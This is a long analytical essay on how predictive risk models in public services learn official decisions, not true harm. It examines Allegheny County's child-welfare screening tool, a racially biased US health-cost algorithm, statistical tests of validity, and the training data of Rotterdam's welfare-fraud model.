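Sources number the later versions differently. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, report that the tool changed substantially on October 26, 2019, including in which children it marked as low-risk. Researchers who obtained the model's weights in July 2021 called that edition version 2.1 and the one in use by 2023 version 3, but the county has applied the label "V3" to scores from as early as July 2019.

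The sources agree on what the tool predicts. In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that every version after the first had predicted removal alone. The department described the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge would order the child's removal within two years of the report. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on spotting harmful AI projects before anyone builds them, also says the tool infers the likelihood of foster care within two years.

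Allegheny County used to say on its public web page that a higher score meant a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement", but it now describes the score there as an estimate of harm. As of October 31, 2026, the county had not announced a new target or model on the page. Probably only the wording has changed, although the county could have retrained the tool since 2024 without publishing the details.

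The new wording is easier to understand but less accurate. A parent who reads that a tool estimates harm may think it was trained on cases of harm, but as far as the county has documented, it was trained on court orders. The builders' own phrase about safety problems that lead a judge to act is more accurate, but it still implies that every order resulted from such a problem.

### What a model of removals learns

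A child is removed only if something happens to the child, or seems likely to, and someone notices, caseworkers consider it serious enough, and a judge agrees. The predictions of a model fitted to removals reflect all of these steps together. The following example uses three invented groups of families and assumes for simplicity that courts remove only children who are in danger.

| Families | Chance of serious harm | Chance that harm leads to removal | Chance of removal |
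|---|---|---|---|
| A, in contact with many county services | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| B, in contact with few | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| C, in contact with few | 30% | 30% | 9% |

A model that predicts removals perfectly ranks A first, although the children in C are in the most danger. It also rates A twice as risky as B, even though the children in A and B are in equal danger.

The fullest criticism of Allegheny's tool along these lines comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), working with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that does statistical work for truth commissions and international courts. The ACLU asked HRDAG to examine whether the tool could be discriminating against parents with disabilities, according to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023). The county gave the researchers training data, model weights and three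 months of scores from early 2021. The researchers published their results in June 2023.

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* asks how anyone can judge the tool's errors when the tool both "predicts future agency actions" and influences them. It describes a feedback loop in which a high score makes an investigation more likely, the investigation may lead to a removal, and the removal then counts as a correct prediction.

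The feedback loop can't have affected the labels of version 2, which end on July 31, 2016, the day before the tool went into use, though those labels do reflect how caseworkers and judges behaved before then. The tool's influence becomes a problem when anyone tests it on later cases or trains a new version on them. The county points out that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't directly sway a decision to remove a child. The score can still affect removals indirectly, because it helps determine which families an investigator visits.

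The researchers also examined the inputs. Everyone in the training data had come to the agency's attention, but some families had far more records in other county systems. In 27% of referrals involving a Black household, someone had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other referrals. For any history in the county jail, the figures were 65% and 40%. These inputs never expire, so a single night in jail stays in a parent's data permanently. Families who pay for private mental health care probably don't appear in the behavioural health data. When the researchers compared people whose inputs were otherwise identical, scores were up to 3 points higher if the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record.

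Leaving out the juvenile probation data lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, and leaving out all inputs that record whether someone was ever in a given system had the same effect. The researchers conclude that including such inputs is a policy choice, since accuracy barely depends on them. This limited point is persuasive, and it gives the county a way to stop penalising people for their distant past with little loss of accuracy.

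Removing the permanent marks would do little about the racial gap, however. Among referrals with five or more individual records, the high-risk rule flagged 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the marks, the gap shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. A model that loses one set of inputs can use others to predict the same removals, so changing the inputs is a poor substitute for changing the target. Part of the gap may also reflect real differences in danger, but the data can't show how much. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also warn that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group.

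The way the county presents scores to screeners adds a further gap between the prediction target and the screening decision. The model predicts removal for each child, but the county labels the whole household by its highest-scoring child. The ACLU gives the hypothetical example of a referral about a 5-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, have scores of 10 and 18. The county would label the whole family high-risk, although the child the caller was worried about has a low score. Under this rule, the tool would have marked 33% of Black households in the test data as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The number of children does not explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size. Combining the scores in some way is reasonable, since staff have to assess every child in the home, but the researchers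 are right that the accuracy figures for individual children don't describe the label that screeners see.

The researchers asked the county for comment twice before publication and had received none when the paper came out. Most of their results concern version 2.1. They note that version 3 brought back recorded mental and behavioural health diagnoses, which version 2 had left out because the county had changed how it classified them.

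Some researchers object to any target like this. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises reviews and design workshops in which people repeatedly found that child welfare algorithms measure what is wrong with a family and ignore its strengths. Allegheny's inputs fit that description fairly well. They include months in jail, past allegations and previous cases, but nothing about a grandmother who lives nearby and takes the children when things go badly.

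### The ethical review and the builders' reply

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social work scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. The county calls the review independent, but both reviewers belonged to the consortium that had won the contract to build the tool.

Dare and Gambrill argued that the tool could be judged fairly only by comparing it with the screeners who were already deciding which families to investigate. Those screeners made mistakes, held biases and stigmatised people without leaving a record anyone could check. The reviewers thought that if a model makes fewer mistakes, refusing to use it also needs a justification. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate instrument available. They also preferred scoring at the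 time of a call to scoring at birth, because a call gives the county some reason to look into a family's records.

The reviewers took the racial disparity seriously. In the county's data, Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system, and the builders' research seemed to show that poverty alone did not explain the differences in referral and removal. The reviewers compared this with the feedback loop in policing, where a model trained on stops of young Black men leads officers to stop more of them without helping them. They thought Allegheny's tool was different because a high score leads to a closer look, which can correct a mistaken score, and the family is then offered help.

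The reviewers attached conditions to their approval. The county had to train staff on the tool's errors, show the scores only to people who needed them, keep monitoring the tool, and pay for enough services. The reviewers also asked why anyone should improve prediction without good evidence that the help that follows works. In the response that Allegheny County published with the review, officials accepted the conclusions. To the question about help, they replied that the immediate intervention was the investigation itself, and that only an investigation could show which families needed services.

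Two parts of the reviewers' argument depend on which outcome the tool predicts. Their claim about accuracy holds for predicting removals, but it applies to protecting children only to the extent that removals reflect danger. Their contrast with police stops holds if families experience an investigation as help. The tool's builders wrote that investigations can harm families, and Samant and colleagues report that families describe them as frightening and invasive. Clearing a family doesn't undo any harm the investigation caused.

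The builders did not equate removal with maltreatment. In their report on version 2, they wrote that true maltreatment rates are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", and that critics have valid grounds to worry that the model predicts how the system responds rather than the underlying danger. Their main response to this concern was to check the scores against hospital records, which caseworkers do not write.

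According to Allegheny County, an analysis of decisions made before the tool was introduced found that staff had screened out 27% of the highest-risk referrals and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. "Risk" here seems to mean the model's own estimate. If so, the figures show that screeners and the model disagreed, and they are evidence of the screeners' mistakes only for someone who already trusts the model.

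A comparison with other tools is more informative. About two-thirds of states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a set of checklists that caseworkers fill in by hand. In California, researchers compared the 7% of children rated most at risk by its risk checklist with the 7% rated most at risk by a model they based closely on Allegheny's. Courts later removed 74.9% of the model's group and 50.3% of the checklist's. Allegations of abuse were confirmed for 33.0% of the model's group and 12.8% of the checklist's. Both outcomes still depend on agency decisions, but a county that replaced its model with a checklist would have the same problem.

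### Targets in New York City and England

Other agencies have picked different outcomes from the same short list. New York City's Administration for Children's Services predicts whether a child in an open investigation will have a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 18 months, and uses the score to choose which investigations get an extra review by senior staff. This target is narrower than Allegheny's and closer to a specific harm. New York can use it because the agency investigates such allegations and records a finding. Allegheny didn't have findings in a useful form for its discretionary referrals. New York's findings still come from the agency's own investigators, and the ones used as the target don't cover severe neglect, so the model isn't trained to predict it.

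In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, tested models on the records of four councils. The models mostly predicted later steps in the councils' own procedures, such as whether a case social workers had closed would come back and escalate to a child protection plan or to care. None of the models met the standard the researchers had set in advance. On average, a model was wrong about six in ten of the children it flagged as at risk, and it missed four in five of the children who went on to have the outcome.

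Allegheny's high-risk flag predicted its own target better, though a little over half of its flags were wrong and it missed a little under half of the removals. The comparison is rough, because the county counts referrals rather than children, has far more linked data on each family than the councils had, and predicts a different event. In all three places, the error rates measure how well a model predicted an official decision. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, count 11 US states with predictive tools in child welfare as of 2021, and report that Illinois, Los Angeles County and Oregon had each shut one down by mid-2022.

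## Testing whether the recorded outcome tracks the harm

An AUC calculated on removals measures how well a model predicts removals. To find out whether the model also predicts harm, analysts need a measure of harm that does not come from the same official decisions. The clearest example of such a test is a 2019 study of a US health-care model that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs.

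### A health model that predicted cost

US health systems and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so many programmes use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a typical tool at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

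The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and their medical records. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so comparing predicted with actual costs would have revealed little wrong. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

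This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts cost correctly will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

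They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

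Each model predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well, yet the one trained on illness selected almost twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total cost. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index of cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In Allegheny County, by contrast, dropping a set of inputs barely changed the racial gap in high-risk flags.

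Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the model trained on illness had been used to choose the sickest of them.

Cost had some justification as a target, because the programme existed partly to save money and the rest of the industry predicted cost too. The researchers' measure of health is also imperfect, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients got less care, their records probably missed more of their illnesses, and the true gap was larger than the study found. Comparing candidate targets need not take much data. *AEquity*, a later method for finding biased outcome labels, was designed for small samples, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes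 a trial of it on 1,024 patient records.

### A perfect model of unequal records

Unequal recording can distort a model of removals in the same way. Suppose two groups of 1,000 children are in equal danger, but teachers, clinics and caseworkers watch one group more closely. Courts remove 60% of the harmed children in the closely watched group and 40% in the other. They also remove 4% of the unharmed children in the first group and 2% in the second.

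| | Closely watched | Less closely watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children harmed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmed and removed | 60 | 40 |
| Unharmed but removed | 36 | 18 |
| All removals | 96 | 58 |
| Recorded rate | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| True rate of harm | 10% | 10% |

A model that predicted removals perfectly would put the average risk at 9.6% for the closely watched children and 5.8% for the other group, making the closely watched children look about 1.7 times as much at risk. Testing the model on more removals would only confirm those figures.

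An analyst who knew how often courts removed harmed and unharmed children could undo the distortion. Let h be the true rate of harm, s the share of harmed children whom courts remove, and f the share of unharmed children whom they remove. The recorded rate r is then hs + (1 − h)f, which gives

h = (r − f) / (s − f).

For the less closely watched group, this is (5.8 − 2) / (40 − 2), or 10%. But removal files contain only r. An analyst who assumed that courts treated both groups alike, and used 60% and 4% for both, would get (5.8 − 4) / (60 − 4), or 3.2%. The same records are therefore consistent with two groups in equal danger, or with one group in three times as much danger as the other.

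Guerdan and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for this situation. The analyst varies the assumptions about recording errors and reports how large the errors would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Here, a modest difference between groups in s and f is enough to create the whole gap.

They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues, including two of the Allegheny tool's builders, proposed in 2018. Whoever runs the test imagines that a model predicts its target perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. For child welfare, Chouldechova's team found that errors in the target would still be a concern. The test is free and needs no data, so an agency can apply it to every candidate target before building anything.

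Mismeasured outcomes are one of five sources of bias in Guerdan and colleagues' framework. The other four come from past decisions: help that changed the outcome, selective labels, groups that the agency investigated more often, and confounding by unrecorded factors that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A perfect record of injuries would correct only the mismeasurement. It would still show what happened after the agency acted, while screeners want to know what would happen if the agency did nothing. Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed 72 experiments on how people work with predictive models, and found that 66 treated the recorded label as the true outcome and assumed that decisions did not affect it.

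### Allegheny's check against hospital records

To check the removal model, the builders of Allegheny County's tool linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, using a statistical method that pairs records likely to belong to the same child. Most children in the county use this hospital, whatever their family's income. Records from a public insurance programme would have covered mainly poorer families.

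A child can have several referrals and several injuries, so the builders paired them in four ways. They used either the child's highest score or the score from a randomly chosen referral, and counted either all injuries or only those after the referral. The comparisons limited to later injuries are more informative, because an injury before a referral may have prompted a doctor to call the hotline. In that case, a link between the injury and the score would be weak evidence that the score predicts injuries.

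Allegheny County also published odds ratios for hospital visits after a referral, comparing high-risk referrals with all others. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for both groups. If an injury followed 10% of the other referrals, a ratio of 1.73 would mean an injury followed about 16% of high-risk referrals. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, which are roughly the range of values compatible with the data.

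| Children | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.73 [1.67–1.80] | 1.46 [1.34–1.59] | 1.71 [1.48–1.97] | 1.23 [0.95–1.61] |
| Black | 1.41 [1.35–1.48] | 1.23 [1.10–1.37] | 1.30 [1.05–1.60] | 0.90 [0.61–1.32] |
| Non-Black | 1.89 [1.79–2.00] | 1.60 [1.41–1.83] | 2.23 [1.83–2.72] | 1.68 [1.16–2.43] |

The injury and suicide columns are evidence for the tool. Children with high scores went to hospital more often for the kinds of harm the county worries about, which would be hard to explain if the score reflected only the habits of caseworkers and judges.

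But the link with abusive injuries is weaker than with injuries in general, although abuse is closer to what the county wants to prevent. Most childhood injuries are accidents. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) found signs of maltreatment in only 3.2% of 260,294 admissions of under-fives to English hospitals for a fracture or a head or neck injury. If the share in Allegheny were similar, doubling the number of abusive injuries would raise the total by only 3.2%. The share is probably higher among children whom someone has already reported, but the ratio of 1.73 must come largely from other injuries. Some of those may result from neglect, and others from dangerous housing or busy roads.

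Injury records also miss a lot of maltreatment. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants* reports that 70% of the maltreated children it studied had no documented injury before doctors diagnosed the maltreatment. Medical records are also a poor replacement for the agency's own records. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* concludes that models built only on insurance claims identify abuse and neglect with low to moderate accuracy. The same paper does support using injuries as a check, because children had more emergency visits for injuries in the year after the first sign of maltreatment in their records.

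#### The weaker links for Black children

All the ratios are lower for Black children, so a high-risk flag is a weaker predictor of which of them will later go to hospital. The county pointed this out but did not pursue it. One possible explanation is that removals depend less on danger, and more on other things, when the child is Black. Another is that the tool flags a larger share of Black children, including more at moderate risk, which would narrow the difference in risk between the flagged and unflagged groups.

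Odds ratios within each group can't show which of these explanations is right. The county would also need to compare the injury rates of Black and non-Black children with the same score, a comparison similar to the one Obermeyer and colleagues made. If Black children with a score of 18 had a lower injury rate than non-Black children with that score, removals would probably overstate the danger to Black children.

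Even that comparison would depend on how doctors record injuries. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) reviews older studies of this problem. In one, doctors treating children with fractures were more likely to look for further injuries, and to report their concerns, when the child was Black or Hispanic. In another, doctors more often missed abusive head injuries in white children. The legal scholar Elizabeth Bartholet has objected that doctors may have seen warning signs that the researchers could not. The studies are also more than twenty years old. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built Allegheny's tool, think that real differences in risk, linked to poverty, probably explain much of the racial gap in child protection. Still, the hospital's category of "abusive injury" depends partly on whom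 doctors suspect. Counting all injuries reduces that problem but includes many accidents.

#### The cancer result

The county included cancer as a "placebo" test. A score that measures danger at home should have little to do with childhood cancer, so a strong correlation would suggest the score was measuring something else. The county found no strong correlation and concluded that the tool was "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only".

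The table does not support the word "only". For non-Black children, who account for more than half of the records, the cancer ratio was 1.68, slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injury, and its interval excludes 1. The overall cancer ratio looks reassuring because it combines 1.68 with 0.90 for Black children. Even the overall interval runs up to 1.61, so the overall link with cancer could be as strong as the overall link with abusive injury, 1.46.

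Chance may explain the result, since childhood cancer is rare and the interval is wide. The records also include a child once for every referral, so a child with cancer and five referrals could count five times. This would make the intervals too narrow unless the analysts corrected for it. But the link could also be real. Sick children see more doctors and nurses, who have a duty to report suspected maltreatment, and a long illness can cause the kinds of family problems that the tool counts. If so, high scores may partly identify families with more hospital contact of every kind, which would also explain some of the link with injuries.

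The hospital check therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the county's. High scores are associated with more injuries and more suicide-related visits, but the evidence does not show that the tool specifically detects harm by parents. The county could learn more by counting each child once and adding several placebo conditions that are more common, such as appendicitis.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

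Psychologists have faced the same problem since they began measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and depression. They call such a thing a construct, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the intended construct. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. A score for danger at home should be higher for children who later go to hospital with injuries. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not mainly capture something else. A depression questionnaire should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety, even though many people have both. Allegheny's check used injuries to test convergent validity and cancer to test discriminant validity.

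Some overlap with the wrong thing is normal, so analysts need a way to decide how much is too much. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test. The analyst names at least one acceptable outcome, such as graduation for a university admissions model, and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The test then has four steps:

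1. On part of the data, convert the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome.
2. On the rest, measure how far each person's probabilities were from what happened. This error is called the loss.
3. For each person, subtract the loss on the acceptable outcome from the loss on the forbidden one.
4. Use a rank test to judge whether the differences are reliably above zero.

The model passes if its losses are lower for the acceptable outcome than for the forbidden one, meaning it predicts the acceptable outcome better. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small. When there are several acceptable outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the forbidden outcome tends to have the largest loss.

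Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but not for race, and a version trained to hide race did not pass for race either. The original model's AUC was 0.63 for the grades it was trained to predict and 0.89 for whether a student was white. Coston also tested COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score, and could not establish that it predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25.

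Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to keep base rates from distorting the comparison, but this removes only part of the distortion, a weakness that matters for child protection. In the law school data, 93% of students were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white, without using the model, would produce an average log loss (a standard measure of error) of about 0.25. For an outcome that splits students evenly, like grades above or below the median, the same approach gives 0.69. A useless score would therefore seem to predict race better than grades. The AUC figures are better evidence of a problem because AUC does not depend on the base rate in this way.

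Cancer is far rarer than removal, so a county that compared them with this test would almost certainly get an inconclusive result, however good its model was. It could instead measure how much the model improves on the base rate for each outcome, or choose a forbidden outcome about as common as the target. For Allegheny, a useful choice might be whether a family had many records in other county systems. If the score predicted having many records much better than it predicted injuries, that would strengthen the critics' concern about heavily recorded families.

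Coston stresses that passing the test is not enough, because a model could predict rearrest much better than race or age while rearrest remained a poor measure of crime. When a model keeps failing despite plenty of data, Coston advises developers to reconsider what they are predicting before they adjust the model.

### When nothing independent records the harm

Many agencies have no equivalent of Allegheny's hospital data. They can still train a model on one outcome and test it on others in their files, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. A model trained to predict removals might be tested on confirmed allegations and new referrals. Agreement between the outcomes helps only if they have different flaws. In the invented example, closer watching would probably also bring more referrals and more confirmed allegations, so all three outcomes would make the closely watched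 children appear to be in more danger. Simulated data do not solve this, because creating them requires the analyst to assume how the recording errors work.

A better option is to measure the harm properly for a sample. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta do this when the outcome they want is slow or expensive to observe. They check whether the sample represents the population, whether the proxy matches the true outcome case by case, whether the two lead to the same overall conclusion, and whether the relationship holds in other settings. The researchers rejected every candidate proxy in two of the six uses the paper describes in detail.

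A county could ask experienced reviewers from outside the agency to assess a random sample of referrals in depth, without seeing the score or the original decision. Their judgments would also contain errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in human labels into those caused by a difficult case, by a reviewer's lasting tendencies and by passing conditions such as tiredness. Having several reviewers assess the same file would reveal much of this error, but not a prejudice they all share. The sample would also have to include referrals that staff screened out. Those files contain the least information because nobody visited the family, so the county would need to find out what happened to the children afterwards.

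## Assembling the training cases: welfare investigations in Rotterdam

Unlike Allegheny County, Rotterdam had outcomes for a random sample of cases. Until 2021 it re-examined some benefit recipients at random and found that about 21% of them had broken a rule. But the city trained its risk model on both this sample and people it had investigated for other reasons, and in the combined data about 50% had broken a rule.

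These figures come from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the journalists sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city later handed over the model but withheld the training data on privacy grounds. The city instead sent charts of each input, but the file behind the charts contained real records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake, and the journalists used the records for their tests.

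### From Accenture's model to the city's own

Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017 with a model from the consulting firm Accenture. In a presentation at the time, Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and a fair distribution of welfare, according to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Accenture's contract ended in 2018, and the city took over development. The firm now calls what it delivered a "startup model".

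City analysts built a new model every year, adding the results of the latest investigations. The journalists examined the version in use in 2020 and 2021, which shared 70% of its inputs with the version from 2017 and 2018.

That version was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person is a woman, and each answer determines the next question. The answers lead to a number for that person. The fitting procedure builds 500 trees one at a time, and each tree after the first corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The software adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the questions depend on earlier answers, the same trait can raise one person's score and lower another's.

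The 315 inputs came from two city systems, one for paying benefits and one for helping people back into work. They included age, sex, district, the length of the person's last relationship and how often the person had emailed the city. Of the 315, 54 (17%) were caseworkers' subjective judgments, for example of how well someone could persuade others. The software recorded a caseworker's written comment as 1 and an empty comment field as 0, so a remark that someone was eager to achieve results had the same effect as a remark that they were not. One input stored the person's language as a number, which was 0 for about half of the people in the training data. City officials could not explain what the 0 meant.

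Officials ranked everyone by score and invited the people at the top for re-examination, usually 1,000 to 1,500 a year, skipping those they had examined recently. The city describes the re-examination as an interview with an income consultant, who follows the same procedure however a person was selected. Lighthouse Reports found that some selections led only to a check of bank statements or proof of address, while others led to home visits in which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. An official review upheld one mother's complaint about such a visit. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, found that since 2018 the city had investigated thousands of people because of high scores and had ended the benefits of hundreds.

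### What the label counted as illegal

The target was whether an investigation had found the benefit unlawful, which the city called "illegality". In the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam defines this as a payment that did not match the recipient's actual situation. It covers hidden jobs and organised fraud, but also mistakes on forms and new flatmates reported late. Welfare recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city told WIRED that many violations happen because people do not understand how to do so.

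Officials have described the goal in different ways. The project was called "analytics uitkeringsfraude", or benefit fraud analytics. After the journalists shared their results, the city told them that it wanted to find changes quickly and adjust payments, so that nobody received too much or too little for too long. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), which contains written answers to the city council, says that a re-examination is not a fraud investigation and that consultants mostly find errors to correct. Fraud investigations are a separate procedure that starts from a specific tip or suspicion, and the city says it has never used an algorithm for them.

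The target is a poor match for either goal. A city that wants to catch fraud needs to separate deliberate violations from mistakes, and the label combines them. Estimates of welfare fraud suggest that this matters. Lighthouse Reports notes that consulting firms put fraud at close to 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors put it at 0.2% to 0.4%. These are shares of money, not people, so they can't be compared directly with Rotterdam's 21%, but the auditors' figures fit the city's statement that most of its findings were errors.

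The label does not record how long a wrong payment lasted, which matters if the goal is to correct payments early. A change that went unreported for two weeks and a job concealed for three years are both labeled 1. A model for early correction might instead predict how many months a wrong payment would continue if nobody checked, or how much the recipient would eventually have to pay back.

Mixing mistakes with fraud also makes a high score hard to interpret. People with poor Dutch may well make more errors on Dutch forms, and a model could predict those errors. The researcher Julia Dressel told WIRED that the system learned from honest mistakes to link poor Dutch with a "propensity for fraud". An office that wanted to help people with the forms could use the same prediction.

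A committee convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, reached a similar view. Its five members included two people from ombudsman's offices and an alderman from another city. In their advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) accept that low literacy can indicate a risk of errors. They would give a city more room to use it if re-examinations were a service that helped people get their claims right. But they judge that Rotterdam's were closer to strict checks, which people find stressful, and they reject literacy as an input for such checks because it is a proxy for ethnic origin. They add that a friendlier letter would not change this judgment on its own, and that staff would have to treat errors first as failures of the system and help people fix them.

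### How people entered the training data

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had invited people through random samples, "theme" studies of a particular question or group (such as all men on welfare in one postcode area), and the risk model itself. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED also list anonymous tips, although the city later said that tips belonged to the separate fraud procedure. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, declined to give WIRED details of how the people in the data had been selected.

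The way investigators choose people can create a pattern in the training data that does not exist in the population. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED illustrate this with tips about women. In an example with invented numbers, 21% of both men and women have broken a rule. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 210 violations. It investigates 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, half of which are correct, and finds 500. A model trained on these 2,000 people will wrongly predict that women are more than twice as likely as men to break the rules, even though nobody intended to discriminate and every label is correct.

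Analysts can reduce this problem if they know how each person came to be investigated. They can weight each case by 1 divided by the person's chance of being investigated. Someone with a 2% chance then counts 50 times, to stand in for similar people whom nobody checked, while someone certain to be investigated counts once. This works for random samples, where the city sets the chance, but not for tips, because nobody knows the probability that a neighbour will phone one in. A simpler solution is to train only on the random sample, or at least to test on it, though this leaves a smaller dataset with fewer violations to learn from.

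Gemeente.nu suggested that using data on all benefit recipients would have been more correct. The city could have come close to that only by investigating more people at random.

It is unclear why violations made up as much as half of the training data. Since the random cases had a rate of about 21%, the others must have had a rate above 50%. If a fifth of the cases were random, it would have been 57%. The model's own selections probably don't explain this, because the city's evaluation suggests that they turned up violations much less often. Theme studies and tips may have found them far more often. The analysts may also have left out some lawful cases to balance the two classes, which is common practice in machine learning.

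Some groups were almost absent from the training data. People under 27 made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have contained about 880 of them, but the training data contained only 52. If half of those 52 had broken a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among young recipients would run from about 36% to 64%, compared with 47% to 53% for a sample of 880. The calculation also assumes that the 52 were typical of young recipients, but they might all have come from one theme study.

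Age was the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next. WIRED concludes that the model's finding about young people rested on a sample too small to be useful. That is fair for people under 27, but the journalists' tests showed scores falling with age across the whole range, and the data contained thousands of older people. The pattern may therefore be real between, for example, the ages of 30 and 60, but little more than a guess for a 22-year-old.

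Because the city retrained the model every year, people the model selected one year could enter the next year's training data. To limit this feedback loop, El Aazani and colleagues recommend changing the selection criteria regularly and continuing to investigate random samples, which show whether a profile is drifting. Rotterdam kept its random samples while the model was running, which should have weakened the loop, but they made up too little of the training data to keep the violation rate in that data near the real one.

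### What a score of 0.50 means

The city described a score near 1 as a high chance of illegality, and the journalists treated the score as a probability. But if half the people in a model's training data have broken a rule, its probabilities will be much too high for a population in which a fifth have.

If the only difference between the training data and the population is the base rate, analysts can correct for it. Let s be the score, t the share of violations in the training data and b the real share. The corrected odds of a violation are

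s / (1 − s) × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)].

For a score of 0.50, with t = 0.50 and b = 0.21, the first and last fractions both equal 1, and the odds are 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266. Dividing the odds by 1 plus the odds gives a probability of 0.21. A recipient who scores 0.50 therefore has an average risk, although the score looks like a 50 percent chance.

The right value of b can also change. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024) reports that 89% of the re-examinations in 2023 found the benefit lawful, which leaves 11% with a violation. It does not describe how the city chose people that year, so the fall from 21% may reflect a different selection rather than better compliance. The table shows how much the choice of b matters.

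| Score from the model | Probability if 21% have broken a rule | Probability if 11% have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 38% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 53% |

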